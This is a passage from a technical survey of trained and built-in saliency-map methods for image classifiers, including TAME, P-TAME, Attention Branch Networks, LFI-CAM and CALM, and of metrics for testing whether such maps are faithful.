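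L-CAM, the method of Gkartzonika and colleagues, reduces the module to a weighted sum of the last layer's feature maps:

$$L^c = \sum_k w_k^c A^k + b^c.$$

This is CAM's formula with a bias added. CAM takes the weights from the classifier, whereas L-CAM learns them by masking training images with the map and checking whether the network still predicts the same class. L-CAM therefore also works on VGG-16, which has no suitable classifier weights. For 1,000 classes, the module has about 0.5 million parameters on VGG-16 and about 2 million on ResNet-50.

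During training, a sigmoid function turns each cell of the map into a value between 0 and 1. One version, L-CAM-Img, enlarges the map and multiplies the image by it. The other, L-CAM-Fm, multiplies the feature maps by the map. Masking the image worked better, with an Average Drop of 12.96% against 16.47% on VGG-16 and 11.09% against 12.16% on ResNet-50.

A coarser grid also helped. When Gkartzonika and colleagues took VGG-16's feature maps after the last pooling step, at 7×7 instead of 14×14, Average Drop with the highest-scoring half of the pixels fell from 45.56% to 37.37%. They suggest the module learns more easily when it has fewer values to combine.

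They then used the maps to study VGG-16's mistakes. For "rugby ball", the maps highlighted players and the pitch, and the network failed on pictures of a ball without them. It recognised soup bowls mainly when they contained food, as most bowls in the training images did. It also tended to miss sunglasses that nobody was wearing.

### TAME: one branch per layer

TAME extends L-CAM to several layers. Each layer has its own branch, which prepares the feature maps in five steps:

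1. A 1×1 convolution replaces each channel with a weighted sum of all the layer's channels at the same position. The number of channels stays the same.
2. Batch normalisation follows.
3. A skip connection adds the original feature maps to the result.
4. The sum passes through ReLU.
5. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the maps to the largest grid among the chosen layers.

A fusion module then stacks the channels of all branches, and another 1×1 convolution turns them into one map per class. If $A_l$ contains the feature maps of layer $l$, the whole calculation is

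$$B_l = \mathrm{up}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(A_l + \mathrm{BN}(W_l A_l))\big), \qquad E_c = \sigma\Big(\sum_l\sum_k v_{l,k}^c B_l^k + b_c\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and training determines $W_l$, $v$, $b$ and the parameters of the normalisation.

Ntrougkas and colleagues used the outputs of the last three pooling steps of VGG-16, which have 1,280 channels in total, and of the last three stages of ResNet-50, which have 3,584. The saliency maps are 28×28 for both networks. The module is small compared with the networks it explains, but its convolutions still have about 1.9 million weights for VGG-16 and 9.1 million for ResNet-50.

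TAME's fusion rule is a learned weighted sum, but the sigmoid makes it behave somewhat like a logical AND. Take the four locations used earlier to compare fusion rules, and suppose that the deep layer contributes 3, 3, −4 and −4 to the sum and the shallow layer 2, 0, 2 and 0:

| | Edge of the object | Inside the object | Edge in the background | Plain background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both layers | 5 | 3 | −2 | −4 |
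| After the sigmoid | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| After rescaling instead | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The shallow layer contributes as much to the background edge as to the object's edge, but the sigmoid keeps the background edge dark. The last row matters because TAME uses the sigmoid only in training. To match other methods, Ntrougkas and colleagues instead rescale the finished maps to the range 0 to 1. Both operations rank the cells in the same order but assign them different values, so the module trains on masks that differ from the maps it later produces.

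### The loss and its trivial solutions

In each training step, the frozen network first classifies the image. The module produces the map for the predicted class $c$, and the network runs again on the image $I$ multiplied by the enlarged map. The label is always the network's own prediction, even if it is wrong. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_1\ln P_c\big(I\odot \mathrm{up}(E_c)\big) + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}E_c(x,y)^{\lambda_4} + \lambda_3\sum_{x,y}\big[(\Delta_x E_c)^2+(\Delta_y E_c)^2\big].$$

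The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when the network still assigns the class a high probability. The second measures the highlighted area, and the third the variation between neighbouring cells, where $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$ are the differences in the two directions. L-CAM and TAME both use $\lambda_1=1.5$, $\lambda_2=2$, $\lambda_3=0.01$ and $\lambda_4=0.3$.

A made-up example shows why all three terms are necessary. Consider four possible 28×28 maps, with assumed probabilities for the masked image:

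| Map | Probability | Cross-entropy term | Area term | Variation term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 0.9 | 0.16 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.16 |
| All zeros | 0.001 | 10.36 | 0 | 0 | 10.36 |
| 144 scattered cells | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 5.76 | 6.29 |
| One 12×12 square | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 1.38 |

The module could leave the whole image visible if it were trained with cross-entropy alone, or hide everything if it were trained with only the area and variation terms. Without the variation term, the scattered cells would have the lowest loss, 0.53 compared with 0.90 for the square. Such a pattern might work by fooling the network, like the mask on the tabby cat.

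The exponent $\lambda_4$ increases the penalty on cells with intermediate values. A cell with the value 0.5 adds $0.5^{0.3}=0.81$ to the area term, so two of them add 1.62, while one cell at 1 and one at 0 add only 1 in total. The area term therefore favours maps with a few bright cells over maps that are grey everywhere.

Gkartzonika and colleagues also trained L-CAM-Img with cross-entropy alone. Average Drop rose from 12.96% to 18.01% on VGG-16 and from 11.09% to 15.93% on ResNet-50. The final rescaling probably explains the increase, since leaving the image unchanged would give an Average Drop of zero. If three cells have the values 4, 5 and 6 before the sigmoid, the mask in training is 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, which hides almost nothing. Rescaling turns 4, 5 and 6 into 0, 0.5 and 1, so what stays visible depends on small differences that did not need to be accurate during training.

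### T-TAME: other classes and vision transformers

TAME's loss uses only the map for the predicted class. T-TAME adds maps for randomly chosen other classes to the area and variation terms. Most of these classes are absent from the image, so the module learns to give their maps low values. This resembles Dabkowski and Gal's use of requests for wrong classes during training.

*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the treatment of other classes can matter. The researchers trained a separate network, the Explainer, to produce masks for VGG-16, with a penalty on the masks of absent classes. On pictures of cats, VGG-16 gave "cat" a probability of 60.6% with the cat mask applied and 6.3% with the dog mask. When they trained the same architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, the figures were 72.6% and 59.2%, so the dog mask left most of the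 evidence for "cat" in place. The two losses differ in other ways too, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap.

The effect of the additional classes on T-TAME itself is unknown. Ntrougkas and colleagues report scores for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 identical to those in the earlier paper, and do not compare training with and without the additional classes.

T-TAME also works with vision transformers and was tested on ViT-B-16, which represents each of an image's 196 patches by 768 numbers. ViT-B-16 also has a class token, which collects information for the final prediction and has no position in the image. An adapter removes this token and arranges the patch values into 768 feature maps of 14×14 cells. The module combines the maps from the last three blocks, which all have the same grid, so combining them cannot increase the resolution.

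CNNs and transformers also need the mask applied at different stages. Both kinds of network subtract the average colour of the dataset and divide by its spread before classifying an image. T-TAME masks the image before this step for CNNs, which turns hidden pixels black, and after it for transformers, which gives hidden pixels the average colour. Using the wrong order raised Average Drop with the top half of the pixels from 27.88% to 73.56% on ResNet-50, from 36.50% to 41.38% on VGG-16, and from 23.64% to 25.49% on the transformer. The quality of a trained map can therefore depend heavily on how the colour of the hidden area affects the network.

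### How many layers are useful

Ntrougkas and colleagues trained several versions of TAME to see which parts of the design matter. The table lists Average Drop for the whole map and for the top 50% and 15% of the pixels, then Increase in Confidence for the whole map and the top 15%.

| Version | Drop, 100% | Drop, 50% | Drop, 15% | Increase, 100% | Increase, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, one layer | 12.10% | 35.81% | 74.19% | 42.10% | 4.85% |
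| VGG-16, two layers | 10.72% | 34.48% | 71.94% | 45.45% | 5.75% |
| VGG-16, three layers (TAME) | 9.33% | 36.50% | 73.29% | 50.00% | 5.60% |
| VGG-16, no skip connection or normalisation | 5.92% | 34.49% | 74.58% | 57.90% | 5.15% |
| ResNet-50, one layer | 11.32% | 29.85% | 79.59% | 43.45% | 3.55% |
| ResNet-50, two layers | 9.48% | 27.83% | 77.95% | 47.05% | 4.25% |
| ResNet-50, three layers (TAME) | 7.81% | 27.88% | 78.58% | 54.00% | 4.90% |
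| ResNet-50, no skip connection | 5.70% | 46.58% | 89.32% | 62.65% | 2.30% |

Adding a second layer improved every measure on both networks. Adding a third gave mixed results, which Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute to noise in the earlier feature maps. On VGG-16, the two-layer version did better on the 15% measures, which they consider the most informative, and the three-layer version did better only when the whole map served as the mask.

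Finer maps did not help either. Taking VGG-16's feature maps just before the pooling steps instead of after them doubles the grid to 56×56. Average Drop hardly changed for the whole map (9.07%), but rose to 77.05% for the top 15%.

Removing the skip connection and the normalisation improved VGG-16's Average Drop from 9.33% to 5.92%. But in the example that Ntrougkas and colleagues show, the map spread over much more of the image and no longer highlighted the important regions. ResNet-50 without the skip connection is a more extreme case, with the best Average Drop in the table for the whole map and the worst for the top 15%.

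*P-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2025), a later paper from the same group on a variant of the same name, tries to measure how much each layer contributes by adding up the trained fusion weights. It concludes that deeper layers contribute more. For ResNet-50, where the last three stages are used, the final stage accounts for 57.1% of the total weight and the one before it for 28.6%. But these two stages also have 57.1% and 28.6% of the channels. For ResNet-18, the shares of all four stages match the channel counts to within 0.2 percentage points. The average weight per channel is thus about the same at every depth, and the deeper layers have a larger share only because they have more channels.

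### Training for the test

TAME's cross-entropy term and Average Drop both depend on the probability of the predicted class for the masked image. Ntrougkas and colleagues also used Average Drop and Increase in Confidence at 15% to choose which training epoch to keep. TAME's good scores against Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and RISE therefore partly measure how well the training worked. The test images were new, so the module did not simply memorise its masks, but a module can generalise to new images and still produce unfaithful maps.

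Opti-CAM optimises the channel weights separately for each image so that the masked image scores as high as possible. In the P-TAME paper's comparison of eight methods on ResNet-50, its Average Drop was 1.27% with the whole map but 90.00%, the worst of the eight, with the top 15% of the pixels.

The comparison also includes ROAD, a test that fills in removed pixels so that the shape of the removed area is hard to see. One of its scores is the share of predictions that stay the same when the least important pixels are removed first, averaged over several amounts of removal. On ResNet-50 it was 68.9% for T-TAME, 71.3% for P-TAME and 73.4% for Grad-CAM, although Ntrougkas and colleagues had tuned P-TAME's loss on ROAD itself. They attribute P-TAME's lower score than Grad-CAM's to its finer grid, since 3,136 cells are harder to rank correctly than 49. That may be part of the reason, but T-TAME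 scored lower than P-TAME with only 784 cells.

### Whose features does the map need?

P-TAME keeps TAME's module but takes the feature maps from a separate classifier, normally a ResNet-18 trained on the same images. During training, the explained network only classifies the original and masked images, so the method does not depend on that network's architecture. The maps have 56×56 cells. P-TAME is not a response-based method, because it does not combine the explained network's own feature maps.

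The scores hardly suffered:

| Explained network | T-TAME: drop, 100% | P-TAME: drop, 100% | T-TAME: drop, 15% | P-TAME: drop, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 9.33% | 7.11% | 73.29% | 76.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.81% | 8.35% | 78.58% | 77.53% |
| ViT-B-16 | 8.19% | 7.50% | 72.89% | 62.69% |

Even a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes and 1% of the images gave an Average Drop of 9.13% for ResNet-50, although this rose to 84.27% at 15%. A low Average Drop is therefore not evidence that a map reflects the network's internal responses. A module could score almost as well by learning where the distinctive parts of each class usually appear.

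Stalder and colleagues' Explainer comes close to this. It takes only the image as input, trains on the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions, and produces masks that they say approach object segmentation. If the classifier misses a bird in a training image, the loss still rewards a mask that shows the bird. They chose true labels partly to explain such missed objects, and they assume the classifier makes few mistakes on its training data.

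There is also evidence that trained modules learn which parts of an image the network uses. L-CAM's maps for "rugby ball" highlight the players and the pitch. A module that had learned only what the ball looks like would not highlight them. Stalder and colleagues' masks for "train" include the tracks. For a picture of a spoonbill, TAME's map for "spoonbill" highlighted the bill, but its map for "flamingo" did not. Other examples are less convincing. VGG-16 mistook a lighthouse for a sundial, and TAME's map for "sundial" highlighted the roof. The map for ResNet-50 also highlighted the roof, although Ntrougkas and colleagues report the mistake only for VGG-16.

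Randomisation tests of T-TAME and P-TAME are inconclusive. These tests replace the explained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and check whether the saliency map changes. T-TAME's maps changed drastically, but they would have changed anyway, because the random weights scramble the feature maps that the module receives. P-TAME's maps also changed, but after training they depend on the explained network only through the predicted class. Unless Ntrougkas and colleagues retrained the module for each randomised network, the test shows only that a different class gets a different map.

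*EXP-CAM* (2025) sets a stricter target by requiring its mask generator to reproduce the frozen network's activations at several layers as well as its output. This makes it harder for a mask to preserve the prediction while changing how the network reaches it.

### Masked images and training data

Freezing the network prevents a serious failure in which the classifier learns to infer the class from the positions of the pixels the mask selects. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train the mask generator together with a new classifier. One of them, L2X, selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its classifier still classified the digit correctly 96% of the time. One pixel doesn't show enough of the image to identify the digit. The mask generator had classified the digit itself and encoded the result in the pixel's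 position, for example with one position for "3" and another for "7".

But a frozen network has to classify masked images unlike anything in its training data, and Jethani and colleagues point out that its output for them may be unreliable. TAME's coarse grid offers some protection because each cell of a 28×28 map covers 8×8 pixels and interpolation smooths the transitions, so the module cannot produce the fine patterns that fool a classifier most easily. Jethani and colleagues instead evaluate masks with a separate classifier trained on randomly masked images. Its training data therefore includes such images, and because the masks are random, it cannot learn to infer the class from the mask itself. However, it is a different classifier from the one a user wants to explain.

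Finally, the module needs training data. TAME's module trained for eight epochs on ImageNet's 1.3 million images with two forward passes per image, or about 20 million passes in total. Score-CAM needs as many to explain 10,000 images on ResNet-50. Each new network also needs its own module. Less training or less data may be enough. P-TAME trains for one epoch, and *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* reports that ten images per class brought its mask network close to its best results. Someone who has only the finished classifier still has to find suitable images, whereas Grad-CAM needs no training images.

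### CE-FAM: maps with names

A saliency map shows where the network found evidence, but not which property of that region it used. A bright patch on a bird's wing could mean that the network used the wing's colour, texture or shape. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) trains a module to produce a separate map for each named concept, such as "blue" or "feather".

The module learns from CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors, with matching images and texts close together. CE-FAM averages every feature map at several layers of the classifier and feeds the averages into a small network $h$, which learns to reproduce CLIP's vector for the image. If $z$ contains these averages and $T_t$ is CLIP's vector for the text $t$, the score of the concept is

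$$S^t = h(z)\cdot T_t.$$

CE-FAM then computes one map per layer as Grad-CAM does, but with the concept score in place of the class score. In each layer, it replaces the most important channel averages with a neutral value, one by one, and it keeps the map of the layer where $S^t$ falls most. The "fusion" in its name refers to the channels within a layer, and the other layers are used only to recognise the concept. Repeating the procedure with the class score measures how much the concept matters for the prediction.

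In one example, ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. CE-FAM found that "yellow" counted strongly against "indigo bunting". When Kuroki and Yamasaki covered the yellow regions, the network classified the image correctly.

The evaluation compared CE-FAM's maps with human-drawn outlines of each concept and with two methods that link a concept to a single channel. A map counted as a hit if its accuracy exceeded 0.5 on a scale where 0 corresponds to a random map and 1 to a perfect one. On ResNet-50, with the best of four candidate maps counted, CE-FAM had a hit rate of 24.7%, compared with 19.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the better of the two single-channel methods. CE-FAM did much better on objects (43.6% against 21.5%) but worse on colours (11.4% against 27.0%), where a single channel may be enough. Using several layers instead of only the last raised its hit rate from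 23.4% to 24.7%. The hit rate was 14.9% when only the top candidate, the one a user would see, was counted.

The concept score measures what CLIP's vector contains and what $h$ can recover from the feature maps. The classifier may not use that information, so the contribution to the class score is the more important part of the explanation. Kuroki and Yamasaki could check these contributions only on examples, because no dataset records how much a concept contributed to a network's prediction.

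## Building the saliency map into the network

Most of the methods so far explain a classifier that is already trained. A network can also use a saliency map to make its prediction. It computes the map partway through, multiplies its feature maps by the saliency map and classifies the result. One forward pass then gives both the prediction and the map, but the network needs a new architecture and new training, so these methods are not post hoc.

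### Attention Branch Network

Fukui and colleagues wanted a map like CAM's without the loss of accuracy. Their Attention Branch Network (ABN) cuts an existing network in two and adds a side branch at the cut:

1. The feature extractor, which is the first part of the original network, turns the image into feature maps $g_k$.
2. The attention branch ends much like a CAM network. It computes one map per class and averages each to get class probabilities of its own. A 1×1 convolution also merges the class maps into one, and a sigmoid limits its values to between 0 and 1. The result is the saliency map $M$.
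3. The perception branch, which is the rest of the original network, receives the feature maps after multiplication by $M$ and makes the final prediction.

The multiplication has two versions:

$$g'_k = M\odot g_k \qquad\text{or}\qquad g'_k = (1+M)\odot g_k .$$

Suppose a channel has a response of 2 on the object, where $M$ is 0.9, and 5 on the background, where $M$ is 0.1. The first version gives 1.8 and 0.5, so the background almost disappears. The second version gives 3.8 and 5.5, so the background is still stronger than the object. Fukui and colleagues use the second version by default because it keeps regions with low map values from dropping to zero.

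The training loss is the sum of two cross-entropies, one for each branch's prediction. The attention branch's loss trains its class maps to predict the correct label, while the perception branch's loss changes the attention map in whatever way improves the final prediction.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, ResNet-110's error fell from 24.14% to 23.28% with the first version and to 22.82% with the second. The second version was also better at three of the four other depths tested. On ImageNet, ABN lowered ResNet-152's error from 22.19% to 21.37%. It also lowered the error of VGG-16 with batch normalisation from 26.24% to 25.55%, whereas CAM's head had raised it.

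Later designs keep the same structure. *Attention Lattice Adapter* (2025) applies it to visual foundation models, which are large pretrained image networks. The adapter again multiplies features by a map and adds a second classification loss, whose weight the user can set.

### One map per image

ABN produces a single map, so a user cannot get a map of the evidence for a second class. LFI-CAM, a successor to ABN, has the same limit. Its developers, Lee and colleagues, describe both methods' output as a map for the class with the highest predicted probability. That description is doubtful for ABN, because the network computes $M$ before the perception branch makes a prediction, and $M$ mixes the maps of all classes. Iida, Komatsu and colleagues, who present a variant of ABN in *Visual Explanation Generation Based on Lambda Attention Branch Networks*, assume that their maps are not specific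 to a class.

In one of Fukui and colleagues' examples, a photograph shows an Australian terrier and a seat belt. The plain ResNet-152 predicted "seat belt", while ABN correctly predicted "Australian terrier" with a probability of 0.99. ABN's map highlighted both objects, so the perception branch must have determined which one ABN predicted, and the map does not show how.

ABN can produce several maps if the network has several tasks. Fukui and colleagues trained the attention branch to produce one map for each of 40 facial attributes, such as smiling or wearing a hat. The maps highlighted relevant areas such as the mouth, eyes or hair, and average accuracy rose from 90.69% to 91.07%.

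### Different maps from equally accurate networks

Lee and colleagues trained several ABNs with different settings on photographs of cats and dogs. The networks were about equally accurate, but their maps for the same image differed widely.

The attention branch's final map may depend on the starting weights or the training settings for two reasons. The branch makes one map per class, so with two classes it has only two maps to merge. It also merges them without estimating how important each channel is. Many different maps can then serve the prediction equally well.

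LFI-CAM therefore learns a weight for each channel instead of learning the map directly:

1. Convert the image to greyscale and shrink it to the grid of the last convolutional layer.
2. Rescale each of that layer's feature maps to run from 0 to 1, and multiply the small image by each one.
3. Feed all these masked images together into a small network, which outputs one weight per channel.
4. Add up the weighted feature maps, apply ReLU and rescale the result.
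5. Multiply the feature maps of a convolutional layer by one plus this map, as in ABN.

LFI-CAM's masking resembles Score-CAM's, but it needs only one pass through the small network instead of hundreds through the classifier. Unlike ABN, LFI-CAM has no separate loss for the attention branch, so the channel weights are trained only through the loss on the final prediction.

To measure stability, Lee and colleagues trained six copies of each network with learning rates from 0.07 to 0.12. They took the most accurate copy as the reference and compared the bright regions of its saliency maps (pixels in the upper half of the value range) with those of the other five. The regions overlapped by at least 60% on average for LFI-CAM and by about 30% for ABN.

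This test used three datasets with two or ten classes, where ABN has few class maps to merge, so the gap may be smaller on ImageNet. Stable maps are also not necessarily faithful. The six copies are different networks, and if they rely on different parts of a cat, their maps should differ. LFI-CAM can only add up feature maps from the last layer, and many of these respond to the main object, so rather different weights could still give similar maps.

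Both methods usually improve accuracy but make the network larger. The next table gives Lee and colleagues' ImageNet errors, with parameter counts in millions in brackets.

| Network | Plain | With ABN | With LFI-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.24% (11.2) | 28.98% (21.6) | 27.75% (17.5) |
| ResNet-34 | 26.69% (21.3) | 25.78% (36.4) | 25.68% (29.9) |
| ResNet-50 | 23.87% (23.3) | 23.10% (43.6) | 22.71% (43.1) |
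| ResNet-101 | 22.63% (42.5) | 21.80% (62.6) | 21.84% (62.0) |
| ResNet-152 | 21.69% (58.2) | 21.40% (78.2) | 21.95% (77.7) |

ResNet-18 with ABN is about as large as a plain ResNet-34, but its error is more than two points higher. ResNet-50 with either method is about as large as a plain ResNet-101 and slightly less accurate. Adding ordinary layers would therefore have improved accuracy at least as much, so the gains don't prove that focusing on the right part of the image helps. They do show that these methods can build a map into the network without reducing accuracy.

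### CALM: the location as a hidden variable

CALM, the method from Kim and colleagues that treats the location of the decisive clue as unknown, puts the map at the very end of the network. If $h_z$ is the estimated probability that the clue is at location $z$, and $g_{yz}$ is the probability of class $y$ given that location, the prediction and the saliency map are

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z h_z\,g_{yz}, \qquad s_z = h_z\,g_{yz}.$$

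Each cell of the map is the probability that the clue is in that cell and the class is $y$. The cells add up to the class probability without rescaling.

The training images have class labels but no labelled clue locations. Kim and colleagues therefore use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden variable and improving the model on the basis of the guess. For the correct class $y$, the guess and the loss are

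$$q_z=\frac{h_z\,g_{yz}}{\sum_{z'}h_{z'}\,g_{yz'}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}=-\sum_z q_z\ln(h_z\,g_{yz}).$$

Suppose two locations both have $h_z=0.5$, and the correct class has a probability of 0.9 at the first and 0.3 at the second. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, which add up to the network's probability for the class, 0.6. Dividing each product by 0.6 gives guesses of 0.75 and 0.25, so the first location counts three times as much in the loss.

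Kim and colleagues also trained a version that minimises $-\ln P(y\mid x)$ directly. On the test with pairs of bird species, it scored 27.3%, seven points below the main version and also below CAM. Its accuracy on birds was far lower too, at 59.6% against 71.8%. This is puzzling, because they compute the guess from the current network and hold it fixed while differentiating, which gives the two losses the same gradient. In the example, the derivatives with respect to the 0.9 are −0.5/0.6 and −0.75/0.9, both about −0.83. The difference must come from some other detail of the training, so these results are not evidence for expectation-maximisation itself.

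Besides losing accuracy on ImageNet, CALM lost 2.0 points on OpenImages, but it gained 1.2 points on CUB. Kim and colleagues explain that the last step is now a plain sum over locations, so the earlier layers have to do more of the computation.

Since the values are probabilities, users can add or subtract the maps of different classes. For an Afghan hound, the map for that breed covered only part of the dog, while the sum over all dog breeds covered the whole animal. On CUB, CALM's maps for single species located birds worse than CAM's (52.5% against 61.1%), but adding the maps for all 200 species raised CALM's score to 65.4%.

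### Correcting the map by hand

Unlike a Grad-CAM map, ABN's map feeds into the perception branch, so editing it can change the prediction. In *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019) took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-152 with ABN had misclassified, redrew each 14×14 map to highlight the correct object, and ran the perception branch again. In one photograph of a Dalmatian and a football, moving the highlight from the ball to the dog changed the prediction from "soccer ball" to "Dalmatian".

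Editing the maps corrected only 168 of the 1,000 wrong predictions, although the person drawing each map knew the right class. Before editing, the right class was already among the network's top five for 810 of the images.

Mitsuhara and colleagues then used corrected maps for retraining. If $M'$ is the corrected map, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{per}}+\gamma\,\lVert M'-M\rVert_2 ,$$

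where $\gamma$ controls the strength of the correction. Only the two branches change, while the feature extractor stays fixed. For ImageNet, 43 people edited 30,917 maps. For birds, the maps came from circles that people had drawn around the parts they needed to tell two species apart. For photographs of the retina, they came from specialists' outlines of diseased areas. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

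| Images | Network | Plain | ABN | ABN with corrected maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 difficult classes | ResNet-18 | 91.00% | 91.60% | 93.80% |
| ImageNet, 10 difficult classes | ResNet-50 | 88.00% | 88.80% | 89.20% |
| Birds, trained from scratch | ResNet-50 | 28.02% | 31.68% | 37.42% |
| Birds, pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 69.27% | 71.68% | 72.07% |
| Retina | ResNet-50 | 95.83% | 97.22% | 99.17% |

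The corrections helped most when the network had little other training. With pretraining, the gain on birds shrank from 5.7 points to 0.4 points. On the 100 most difficult ImageNet classes, the corrections lowered the error of a larger network by only 0.28 points, from 31.16% to 30.88%. The gain on the retina collection amounts to about four of its 201 images.

In *Attention Mining Branch for Optimizing Attention Map* (2021), Iwayoshi, Mitsuhara and colleagues tried to automate the correction. Their method removes the highlighted region from the feature maps, classifies what is left and penalises any probability the network still assigns to the correct class. If part of the bird lies outside the highlight, the penalty pushes the map to include it. ResNet-50's accuracy on birds rose from 31.68% to 33.53%, about a third of the gain from human maps. On dog breeds it rose by only 0.18 points.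 The new branch shares its weights with the perception branch, so the network could also reduce the penalty by getting worse at recognising partly hidden birds, without improving the map.

Recent methods take corrected maps from other sources. *Learning to Look* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to generate a map for each class or concept. An additional loss then trains a CNN to produce saliency maps closer to these. *CAMAL* (2026) uses outlines of the relevant regions. When the most highlighted pixels were removed, the confidence of the network trained this way fell faster than with an earlier method.

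### Whether a built-in map is an explanation

The editing experiment shows that ABN's map affects the prediction, which no post hoc map does, but the map does not necessarily show the reasons for the prediction. With the default formula, a map value of 0 leaves the features unchanged and a value of 1 only doubles them, so features in a dark region can still determine the predicted class. Iida and colleagues avoid this by using the first formula and setting map values below a threshold to zero, which blocks the features in those cells.

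Blocking a cell does not remove that part of the image from the calculation, because the feature extractor has already mixed neighbouring regions and a highlighted cell can contain information from a dark one. After the multiplication, the perception branch applies more layers, where a highlighted feature can count for the class, count against it or have no effect. The map has no sign to distinguish these cases. In CALM, only a sum follows the map, so each cell's contribution to the probability is exact. As with CAM, this does not hold for individual pixels.

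The map also leaves out whatever the attention branch used to draw it. Jethani and colleagues proved a related result for methods that train a mask generator together with a classifier and penalise large masks. If a feature only determines which other features matter, the best mask under their training objective omits it. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Doctors judge a patient's risk from heart imaging if troponin is abnormal, and may use a chest X-ray instead if it is normal. The mask generator can use the troponin value to select the right test and leave troponin out of the explanation. The proof does not cover ABN, because ABN does not penalise large maps. However, ABN's attention branch also receives the whole image and could use a clue in the background to decide where to highlight.

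Built-in maps have no clear advantage in deletion and insertion scores. Mitsuhara and colleagues compared ABN's maps with Grad-CAM's before any human correction. On birds, ABN was better on both metrics with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 but worse on both with ResNet-18. On the retina photographs, it was worse on both with all three networks. With ResNet-50, ABN had a deletion score of 0.384 and an insertion score of 0.652, compared with 0.285 and 0.747 for Grad-CAM. Retraining with the specialists' outlines raised ABN's insertion score to 0.892, but its deletion score of 0.310 was still worse than Grad-CAM's.

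Many researchers who build attention into a network do not use its map as the explanation. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, finds that few brain-imaging studies do so, and describes one on autism that trained an attention module and then explained the network with Grad-CAM. Miguel, Neves and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Attention for Explainable Histological Classification with Convolutional and Hybrid Models*, did the same for microscope images of tissue. They removed the attention branch's own classification loss and added a reward for the entropy of $M$:

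$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{per}}-\gamma\Big(-\sum_{x,y}M(x,y)\ln M(x,y)\Big), \qquad \gamma=10.$$

The reward should favour maps that are neither too concentrated nor too diffuse. But each term is largest when $M(x,y)=1/e$, or about 0.37, so the reward is highest for a uniformly grey map. Multiplying by such a map scales every location equally, so it doesn't focus the network on any region.

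Miguel and colleagues evaluated the Grad-CAM maps with ADCC, which combines Average Drop, coherency and complexity. Averaged over five datasets, ADCC rose for four of the six networks and fell slightly for the other two. ResNet-50 had the largest gain, from 47.72% to 63.37%, but its accuracy fell by 9.83 points. ConvNeXt gained 8.74 points in ADCC and 4.58 points in accuracy.

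## Testing whether a saliency map is faithful

Researchers can compare a saliency map with the object in the picture or with the network's behaviour. Tests that use bounding boxes, outlines or the pointing game make the first comparison, and a map can fail them even if it correctly shows what the network relied on. One T-TAME map highlights mainly the head of a Siamese cat, and Ntrougkas and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on the head. The map would score poorly on a test based on the cat's outline because it misses the body.

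Domeniconi and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which every X-ray that shows a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on these images will learn to detect the cross. A map that highlights the cross is correct, but a doctor would probably call it bad. A map that neatly covers the tumour would look better, but it would hide the network's reliance on the cross.

Nobody knows in advance what the network used in a real photograph, so tests of faithfulness change the image or the network and check whether the result fits the map.

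### One dark pixel

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a map can score well on both Average Drop and Increase in Confidence without depending on the image. A map of all ones gets a perfect Average Drop but an Increase in Confidence of zero. The paper's "Fake-CAM" changes one pixel of that map, setting the top left corner to 0. On ResNet-50 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it had an Average Drop of 0.38% and an Increase in Confidence of 47.54%. Score-CAM, the best real method, did worse on both, with 8.61% and 46.00%.

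Fake-CAM blackens only one corner pixel, which moves the class probability very slightly up or down. The Increase in Confidence metric counts every rise, however small, so Fake-CAM scores about 50%. That was higher than all the real methods on four of the six networks tested.

An uninformative map is less likely to score well on deletion. Fake-CAM's deletion score on ResNet-50 was 38.06%, compared with 13.33% to 17.49% for the real methods (lower is better). Insertion is less reliable, because on VGG-16 Fake-CAM scored 35.70% and Grad-CAM 19.56% (higher is better), even though Fake-CAM ranks all pixels equally except the one in the corner.

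### ADCC

Poppi and colleagues designed ADCC, the score that Byun and Lee later used for ReciproCAM, to penalise maps that highlight too much. Its three parts are:

- Average Drop (AD), written as a fraction.
- Coherency (Coh), the correlation between the original map and the map that the same method produces for the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Complexity (Com), the average value of the map, which is 1 if everything is bright.

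ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, with Average Drop and complexity subtracted from 1 so that higher is always better:

$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coh}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{Com}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{AD}}}.$$

A harmonic mean is low if any one part is low. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is practically zero. The results for ResNet-50 were as follows:

| Method | Average Drop | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
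|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.01% |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99% | 82.80% | 22.24% | 75.27% |
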